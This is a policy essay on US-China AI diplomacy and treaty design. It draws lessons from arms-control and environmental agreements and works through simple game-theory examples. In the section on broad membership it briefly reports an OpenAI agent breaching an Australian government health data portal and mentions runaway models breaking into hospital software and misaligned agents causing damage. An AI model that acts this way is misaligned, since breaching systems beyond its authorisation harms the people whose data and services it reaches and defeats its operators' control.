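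The treaty was still worth having because it ended American, British and Soviet testing in the open air and the fallout from it. But fear of fallout had driven public pressure for a complete test ban, and much of that pressure faded once most of the fallout was gone.

### What splitting costs

The underground tests show two of the drawbacks. Activity moves to whatever the agreement leaves out, and that issue can go unsettled for decades. A cap on computing power for training could likewise push developers to spend more on data and algorithms. Before splitting off an issue, each side should work out what the other would do if it were left unrestricted. Reagan did so with the shorter-range missiles and kept them in the agreement.

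A party can also lose leverage by splitting off an issue. Gorbachev wanted a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office. In October 1987, with the INF Treaty almost ready, he pressed Shultz to agree on the main provisions of that second treaty in time for the Washington summit. Shultz was noncommittal, and they parted without setting a date for the summit. Gorbachev came to Washington in December and signed the INF Treaty anyway. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, the leaders told their negotiators to keep working towards ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery systems each. The two countries did not sign the second treaty, START, until July 1991, after Moscow had stopped linking it to space weapons too. Still, it is hard to say that Gorbachev lost much by splitting up the package, because the package had not moved Reagan on SDI at all.

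In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) argues that parties may hold out for years, even though the delay hurts both of them, because the deal will last a long time. A standard view in political science was that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other far into the future, because a state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. Fearon accepted this as an account of enforcement, but added that a long future also makes good terms more valuable, so each side has more reason to wait for them. He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which the delay hurts both sides until one gives in.

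A simplified example shows the effect. Two states can sign either of two versions of a deal, and the deal will end in a fixed year whenever they sign it. Each state gets 4 a year under the version it prefers and 2 a year under the other. If a state holds out for a year, it loses the 2 it could have had by giving in. If its rival gives in at the end of that year, it gains an extra 2 in every year that remains. With *T* years to run and a probability *p* that the rival gives in, holding out for the year pays when

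2*p*(*T* − 1) > 2, or *p* > 1/(*T* − 1).

A state should hold out over a deal with five years to run only if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that its rival will give in, but a chance of about 3.5 percent is enough if the deal has 30 years to run. Both states make the same calculation, so they can deadlock over a long deal even when each thinks the other is unlikely to give in.

Fearon's argument suggests that China would long resist a permanent limit on AI training that locked in the American lead, because the terms would be lopsided and would last. A short first agreement would lower the stakes, since the side with the worse terms could soon renegotiate them. But it would also give each side less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

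### Sorting the disputes between Washington and Beijing

American negotiators have already split off export controls. When Bessent proposed the incident channel in September 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that these controls are the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Beijing accepted the channel within a week anyway. For light commitments, then, Beijing appears to treat its demand for chips as negotiable.

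The same is unlikely over a cap on training. How much China would give up under a cap depends on how much computing power it would otherwise have, so the cap and China's access to computing power are linked, as long-range missiles and missile defence were. Beijing could reasonably refuse to discuss one without the other.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a more awkward case. Almost all of China's models are open-weight. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises Washington not to use safety talks to press China to restrict these models. Beijing would see the pressure as a covert attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington would be demanding a restriction that it does not impose at home, where its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open models.

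That apparent red line may be changing. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, China is moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, partly because its leaders fear that the United States could use them against Chinese networks.

Excluding open models entirely would also leave a testing agreement with very little to test in China. An evaluation cited in Tech Policy Press found that the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models do. Users can strip out safeguards after downloading a model, and nobody can recall the copies. It would be better for the two governments to split the issue. They could agree on which tests a model should go through before its weights are published, and leave out whether a country may publish them.

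Distillation can stay out of safety talks for the simpler reason that Washington can do much about it without Beijing's consent. In June 2026, for example, it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, though it later lifted the restriction on one. A Chinese promise not to distil would also be hard to check, because a question asked to harvest training data can look like any other. But distillation matters much more if the leading country slows down, since a rival that can copy frontier models cheaply would catch up sooner. That is presumably why Amodei combines his call for pacing with measures against unauthorised distillation, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

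The pace of research is the clearest example of something states cannot yet verify. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for pacing so that work on risk prevention could keep up. He proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but cannot measure a rate of self-improvement. From the outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions.

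Amodei's later proposal partly answers this. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Nobody knows how to measure "the pace of progress" directly, but an evaluator with access to a company's records could check whether it had waited 60 days. For two rival governments, the obstacle would then be access rather than measurement, and negotiators overcame that kind of obstacle in 1987. Neither government has offered the other such access, so for now they would do better to defer the question of research pace and, unlike the negotiators of 1963, set a date for returning to it.

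### What the two countries have carved out so far

The two clearest results so far concern military decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement. Each government had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept to it without the other. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

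The Lima wording does not define "human control", so a president who had two minutes to approve a strike recommended by a model might count as in control. It also leaves unclear whether "the decision" includes the warning systems that would alert the president to an attack. The statement provides no way to check compliance, although checking matters less when each side wants to keep the promise anyway.

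McGuire called the statement sensible but doubted that it could serve as a template. Writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he thought nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen six months later appears to go well beyond nuclear weapons.

It is hard to tell how much further the understanding goes. Bessent described it in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would include a drone choosing a target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which might not cover that choice. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the governments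 still have to settle which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Chinese wording is even broader. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Washington had not published its own account by the day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If "major" means something like starting a war, McGuire was more or less right, because neither army was likely to let a machine make that decision. If it covers individual strikes, both countries have promised to give up something useful.

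### Parallel steps without exchange

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes taking bargaining out of the safety talks. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would take precautions for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would still meet to compare emerging threats and testing methods, such as how to find out whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operators.

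Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build more capable models. Sheehan suggests weighing the two effects. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it.

Sheehan does not expect the United States and China to trust each other. He thinks American experts can tell from a technical conversation whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, even if they cannot tell what Beijing will do about it. Without such contact, leaders in each country will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win the race. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials wanted only to trade safety measures for chips, because he thinks they would do safety work badly if it were a grudging concession.

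MacCarthy and Schonander take up the idea and would postpone red lines and limits on model releases until the two sides have built some confidence. The approach may also suit Beijing, because talks in which neither side makes demands are harder to see as an attempt to contain China. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another such attempt, as the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*.

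The main objection is that parallel steps give up leverage. McGuire, who wrote before Sheehan, expects dialogue to build useful relationships but not to change what Beijing wants. He would tighten export controls during the talks to eventually secure a binding limit, while Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus.

Whether states need an exchange of commitments depends on the precaution. Suppose a state loses 1 unit of benefit by testing its own models but gains 2 units in protection. It comes out 1 unit ahead whatever its rival does, so parallel steps are enough. Now suppose a state loses 4 units by slowing down and gains only 1 in protection, but gains another 5 whenever its rival slows down. It would lose 3 units overall by slowing down alone but gain 2 if both slowed down. With only parallel steps, neither would start, though both would be better off if they did. They need an enforceable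 exchange, because each would gain even more if only its rival slowed down.

Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly, at a pace that depends on the technology. Amodei warned in September 2026 that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. If he is right, the two countries may need to negotiate a slowdown before parallel steps have built much confidence. But if McGuire is right that China will accept no serious limit while it thinks it can catch up, refusing to compare testing methods in the meantime would not make China accept one sooner.

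## Choosing whether to start with two states, a small group or everyone

A few governments can usually agree on stricter promises than many can, because fewer have to agree. But a strict agreement among a few leaves everyone else free to do what it forbids. Political scientists call this a trade-off between depth and breadth. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. By that measure, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons had almost no depth.

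In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the same three argued that founders can soften the trade-off by choosing the order in which states join. The states that want the most cooperation should start, write the rules and admit the others over time, beginning with the keenest. A latecomer must accept the existing rules or stay out, so it has less chance to weaken them than it would have had as a founder.

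### A treaty among five states

In an invented example, states A, B, C, D and E want rules on AI training with a strictness of 8, 7, 4, 3 and 2, on a scale where 0 means no rules. If all five negotiate together and any of them can veto a tightening, they can raise the standard only to 2, because E would veto anything stricter. If A and B negotiate alone, they can agree on 7.

Whether that helps A and B depends on what the others do next. Suppose belonging to a group is worth 2 to a state for every other member, perhaps because members share test results and sell each other chips. Suppose also that a state loses 1 for every point between the group's standard and the one it wants. In a group of *n* states with standard *s*, a state that wants *p* then gets

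2(*n* − 1) − |*s* − *p*|

and a state that stays alone gets 0.

| Outcome | Standard | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five negotiate by consensus | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| A and B agree, the rest stay alone | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B agree, C, D and E form a rival group | 7 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A and B relax their text, and the rest join in turn | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

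C is the natural first recruit. Joining at a standard of 7 would give it a payoff of 1, which is better than staying alone. But C could get 2 by forming a looser group with D and E, so it turns down A and B, leaving them worse off than if they had invited everyone at the start and settled for a standard of 2.

A and B can avoid this by relaxing their text to 5.5 when C applies. C then gets 2.5 by joining, more than it would get in the rival group, and A and B each gain half a point from having a third member on those terms. Once C has joined, D's only other possible partner is E. Pairing with E is worth 1 to D, while joining the larger group is worth 3.5, so D joins. E then has no partner left and joins too. All five end up with a standard of 5.5, far above what they would have reached by consensus.

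A latecomer joins if membership is worth more than the gap between the standard it wants and the one on offer, and if it can't do better in a group with other outsiders. Its choice also depends on what it expects those outsiders to do. C would join at 7 if it were sure that D and E would follow, because it would end up with 5. It forms a rival group partly because it can't count on them. The example leaves out free-riding, though a real outsider would benefit from the founders' restraint without joining.

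D and E have a legitimate complaint, because they get 5.5 and 4.5 as latecomers but would have got 7 and 8 if everyone had negotiated together from the start.

European integration produced both outcomes. In 1957, six countries signed the treaty founding the European Economic Community. Britain wanted free trade without the common policies, so in 1960 it set up a looser association with six other outsiders, but a year later it applied to join the stricter group. By the time it joined in 1973, the founders had agreed on a farm policy and shared access to fishing waters without Britain's input. Norway's voters had rejected membership on the same terms.

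A latecomer that gets a veto when it joins can block any later tightening of the standard, though it can't loosen the existing one. This is a serious problem for AI, where a training threshold could be out of date within a year or two. Founders should settle how the group will update its rules before they admit anyone who wants weaker ones.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests

In 1990 the United States held roughly 30,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the Soviet Union roughly 40,000, together most of the world's stock. About 40 states had spent years drafting a worldwide ban at a conference in Geneva, without knowing whether the two powers would give up their weapons. On 1 June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons, to destroy at least half of their stocks by the end of 1999, and to let each other's inspectors check.

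The two powers also wanted to keep 500 tonnes each until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the worldwide ban. Other governments objected to a treaty that would disarm them while the superpowers stayed armed. Bush dropped the demand in May 1991, much as A and B relaxed their text to win over C. The Geneva conference finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention the next year, and 130 states signed it in Paris in January 1993. The 1990 accord never took effect, but the convention made it unnecessary by requiring both powers to destroy all their chemical weapons.

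The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, and no particular state had to be among the 65. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, and Russia about six months after. Members also had to stop trading certain chemicals with non-members, which gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby the Senate for ratification.

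The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has a very different rule. It takes effect only when 44 named states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing unless India, Pakistan and Israel were bound too. India saw the rule as an attempt to force it to join and blocked the text in Geneva, where every member had a veto. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, and the treaty is still not in force.

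The rule is hard to meet even if each named state is very likely to ratify. If each of the 44 had an independent 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 10 percent. In practice the odds are worse because the states' decisions are not independent, and some of the hold-outs are waiting for others to ratify first. Most observers expect China to wait for the United States, and Pakistan for India.

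The rule ensures that no nuclear power has to stop testing while a rival on the list carries on. The treaty has also been of some use, since its monitoring stations operate anyway and only North Korea tested in the 25 years after India and Pakistan did in 1998. But the negotiators could have had most of the rule's protection with a much shorter list. For a cap on AI training, naming the United States and China adds little risk because each would insist that the cap could not start without the other, whereas naming every country with a large data centre would give each of them a veto.

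### The US-China track in 2026

The US and Chinese governments gave different accounts of their AI talks from the beginning. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covered soybeans, beef, 200 Boeing aircraft and new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention AI. The Straits Times later described the dialogue as an idea the leaders had discussed in May but not formalised.

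Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters that the two countries had set up the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry counted the meeting as the first session and placed it under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2024, the US National Security Council and State Department had led the American side, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts. The new arrangement gives AI a place in talks that both presidents care about, but a collapse of the trade truce could now end the dialogue too.

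Trump and Xi then met in Washington for a three-day summit. Beforehand, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of keeping AI under human control. Yet the texts the two governments published on 25 and 26 September match almost word for word, as quotations in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. Both record a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and an agreement to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

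The main disagreement was over what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept using "artificial intelligence". The dispute is trivial, but it suggests that when the US reports an agreement, China may only have declined to object.

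The channel was more a plan than a working hotline. The two governments had left the meaning of "incident" open, and by mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two sides would probably start with incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Attacks would be much harder for a government to report, since it might have to accuse someone or incriminate itself.

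Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that the two countries do not need to trust each other before setting up a channel; they only need to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. He suggested naming contact points and agreeing on how to classify incidents. But even if a channel is well designed, one side may not answer. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, points out that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a line built for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect him.

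Expectations rose before the third summit, in Shenzhen. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the presidents' meeting on 19 November, both Trump and Xi called for cooperation on AI, but the account describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

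The next day Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, or when or how they would be set up. His tone had still changed since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails. In China, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) attributed the idea to Trump and did not confirm that Xi had agreed to it. The understanding on military decisions likewise rests on Bessent's account.

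Only the dialogue and the channel promised in September appear in both governments' published texts. Bessent expected the testing exchange and Trump announced the guardrails, but a negotiator should not yet treat either as a commitment by China.

The next chance to firm them up is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian newspaper AiF (*Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). They will have less time for AI because, AsiaOne reports, they also have to settle tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports from each country and the future of the trade truce.

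### The wider tracks

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and other experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every member state can take part. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, but the United States still voted against the list of panel members in February 2026.

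China is building its own organisation while also supporting the UN. At an annual conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework on AI "as soon as possible", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. At the same conference a year later, Xi asked for shared rules and technical standards, and China formed its partnerships with 28 nations. China also used its two-state talks to promote the wider track. Its account of the 2024 Geneva meeting said the UN should play the leading role, according to Geopolitechs.

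Government testing bodies cooperate on more technical work. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and have since tested models jointly. China is not a member. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, has also called for a global pact.

Washington has shown that it can assemble small groups quickly. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains for AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Britain, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration is about security rather than safety, and it would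 be an awkward base for a safety agreement because most of the signatories want to protect their technology from China.

Of these forums, only the UN includes both powers and nearly everyone else. The G20 also includes both, but its American hosts have cut 16 working groups to four tracks and are focusing on deregulation, energy and innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that as early as July the US was treating the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet.

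### The case for two

The simplest reason to start with the United States and China is that an agreement between them would cover most of the world's frontier models. It is also the only kind of international agreement Trump seems willing to make. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told the other Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day he promised guardrails with Xi. He has two years left in office, so a binding worldwide treaty that includes the United States is unlikely before 2029.

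People who have dealt with both governments mostly recommend a narrow agenda. Kimmel asked 13 of them to rate twelve possible topics by value and by the chance of progress. The seven former US officials, who had negotiated with China, gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other six, who came from unofficial dialogues and AI safety, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading topics included AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons and the risk from terrorists and other non-state groups. The sample is tiny and comes from his own contacts and their referrals.

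Chinese experts give similar advice. One at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred specific areas where Chinese and US interests overlap, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

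Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would start with the states that want the deepest cooperation, whereas the United States and China are the obvious founders because they are the most capable. In the example, they may be closer to D and E than to A and B. If D and E write the first text, its depth stops at 2, and leaving the other states out makes it no deeper. But a strict treaty among states without frontier developers would restrain almost no one.

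### The case for a small group

A somewhat larger group would make most sense for limits on training, because the United States and China can't enforce those alone. If a cap applied only in those two countries, a developer could move its training to the Gulf or Southeast Asia. A useful group would therefore include the main hosts of large data centres, and probably the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. It could still be small enough for all its members to negotiate together.

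Trump's plans for data centres would change which countries belong in the starting group. On 20 November he said he would not let American companies build them abroad, according to KJZZ. If he follows through, fewer foreign hosts will matter to a cap on American models, but host countries will also have less to lose by staying outside the agreement.

The danger is that the United States and China each build their own group. The United States already has its technology partners and China has its 28, and these could become something like the rival blocs in the example. Members of each bloc would then have an interest in keeping the two separate. This is a good reason to put both countries in the same small group from the start, even if that makes the first text weaker.

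### The case for everyone

States outside the two-state talks have good reason to worry about the outcome. In May, Bessent said the plan for AI guardrails was to put in American practices and values and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. D and E in the example lost several points that way, and the governments that objected to the 500 tonnes in Geneva feared something similar. A state with no say in the rules may also feel less obliged to keep them.

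A country left out of a two-state agreement may also be the one that gets hurt. VOA mentions that Australia reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, or any other country whose hospitals run on software that a runaway model can break into.

Some advocates of broad membership also expect a shallow agreement to deepen gradually as governments' experts work together and the governments become more ambitious. Downs, Kyle Danish and Barsoom were sceptical of this idea in a 2000 study of environmental treaties, subtitled "Triumph of Hope or Experience?" The test ban also gives little reason to expect such deepening. Nearly every country supports it, but this has not led the nine countries whose ratification is still needed to ratify.

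### Matching the start to the commitment

An incident channel works with two users, so the two governments need not wait for others before opening one. But they should design it so that others can connect later, with definitions and contact rules that they are willing to publish. Sun, the Tsinghua researcher, has proposed a similar approach for nuclear weapons, which would extend the US-China consensus on human control to the other nuclear powers, according to AI Safety in China. That would be a small change for Britain, for instance, and would not require the United States and China to renegotiate anything.

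Joint testing could start in two groups at once, with the existing network of institutes continuing to develop methods while the United States and China compare theirs. Bringing China into the network would avoid having to reconcile two sets of tests later, but its current members would have to be comfortable sharing what they know with China.

A training cap should begin with the United States and China, which would have to accept the largest cuts, and they should be the only states named as essential to its entry into force. Other states could be treated as they were in the chemical weapons talks, where the Geneva conference kept drafting while the superpowers bargained. This let other states see the two-state terms early and object to the worst of them while Bush could still change his mind. The UN dialogue could serve the same purpose without having the power to approve or block a cap.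 The United States would have to tolerate a forum it dislikes, but it would learn which terms the states hosting data centres will refuse before it has fixed those terms with China.

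## Paying reluctant states to join

A training cap that began with the United States and China would soon need to include other countries that host large data centres, and some of those will want payment. Environmental treaties have used such payments for decades, but economists who studied these treaties in the early 1990s found that paying a new member can give the payers a reason to leave.

### A treaty among ten equal states

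Because no court can force a state to keep its treaties, Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies agreements that hold only as long as no member gains by leaving.

In an invented example, ten equal states can each restrain their AI training. A state that does so loses 3.5 but makes all ten states, including itself, safer by 1. No state would restrain itself alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If *k* states do it together, each of them gets *k* − 3.5, and each outsider gets *k* without giving anything up.

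| States restraining themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

A group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 0.5 and would quit too, so the leaver would end up with 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state would not join, because it would get 1.5 as a member and already gets 4 outside. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and each of the six outsiders gets eight times as much as each member.

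The number of states that stay in an agreement depends on the model's assumptions. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version of Barrett's model in which each additional unit of restraint costs a state more than the last. In that version, only three of ten states stay in, and they achieve about 12 percent of the gain from full cooperation.

The four members could try to pay a fifth state to join. That state would get 1.5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so it needs at least 2.5, or 0.625 from each member. Its restraint is worth 1 to each of them, so each payer comes out 0.375 ahead. But with five members, no single one is essential any more, because the other four still have reason to carry on if one leaves. A payer that leaves would get 4 instead of 0.875, and all four payers can work this out.

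Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) showed in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* that a group's members can enlarge it by paying others to join, even until it includes every country, but that this takes some form of commitment. Suppose the four founders bind themselves to restrain their training whatever happens. Each recruit costs the founders 2.5 in total and brings them a total benefit of 4, so they should pay all six to join. The founders then pay 15 in total and end up with 2.75 each, while the recruits get 9 each. A founder that broke its word once all six had joined would also get 9, and the promise becomes harder to keep as more states are recruited.

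Two founders would lose by paying a recruit to join, because its restraint would be worth 2 to them together but cost them 2.5. The United States and China would therefore each have to value a recruit's restraint at more than 1.25, which is higher than the example assumes, or find other states to share the cost.

A state may need to be paid to stay in a treaty even if it prefers that treaty to none. In the example, every state gets 6.5 under the full treaty and 0 with no treaty, but a state that leaves the full treaty gets 9. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, conclude that the payment must cover what a state would gain by leaving, even if that is more than the treaty costs it.

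### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the coolants and propellants that were destroying the ozone layer. China and India stayed out because both expected to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people and wanted money and technology before they would make them without CFCs.

In June 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion from richer members. It pays only the extra cost of compliance, such as the cost of converting a factory to another coolant. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production over about ten years, in yearly instalments that depended on audits.

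The protocol also limited trade with non-members. Members stopped buying CFCs from them in 1990, and later stopped selling them CFCs and buying their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could not profit from selling CFCs to members, and its exporters risked losing their markets.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have now phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The money, the trade limits and the chemical industry's new substitutes all contributed, though it is hard to say how much each did. But China and India had named money as their condition for joining, and they joined soon after they got it.

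Payments would be harder to set for an AI fund than for the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. An engineer can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory away from CFCs, but nobody knows how much a country loses by not training a frontier model.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered states technology rather than money for joining. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In exchange, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with states that complied with international safeguards.

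The direct payments have been small. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation fund has recently had about €90 million a year for projects such as cancer treatment and crop research. Reactors are worth much more, but countries mostly pay for those themselves.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) contrasts this relative success in limiting proliferation with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

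Access to peaceful nuclear technology was probably only part of the reason states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan, which could have built bombs, also had American protection. But supplying the technology gave the United States something to withhold. In 1976 South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to cut off civilian nuclear help and reconsider the alliance.

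The payment could also help a country build the weapon. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, though other scholars dispute this.

### Which states to pay, and with what

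Most states would give up almost nothing by signing a training cap, because they could not train a frontier model anyway. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5, which leaves 5 percent for everyone else. The states worth paying are the few that have, or could soon attract, enough chips to train a dangerous model. Paying only them would cost less than in the ten-state example. The studies that Osmani and Tol review found that payments can raise membership when countries differ.

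*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) is the main study of what AI powers could offer. It groups the benefits into money, access to finished models, and development resources such as computing power. A negotiator choosing among them needs to know whether the provider can withdraw the benefit after a breach, and whether it would speed up the AI race.

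Reluctant states could be paid in computing power, either rented or delivered as chips. A payer can cut off rented computing at any time, but it can't easily recover chips it has delivered. A recipient could use either to train models, which could speed up the race. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could check what kind of work customers are running, which is another reason to rent. Computing power would also keep its value during a pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could bring years of growth if there were enough data centres to run them.

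Computing power alone may be of little use to a poorer country. Gill and Dhar point out in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure* that processors in Hyderabad do little for a researcher in Accra without rules for access, scheduling and data sharing. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access.

A developer can switch off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has handed them over. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers both routes for a jointly trained model. Users could reach it directly over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each member state could hold a copy, adapt it and sell access locally. Local copies give members more independence, but each one adds to the risk of theft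 or misuse.

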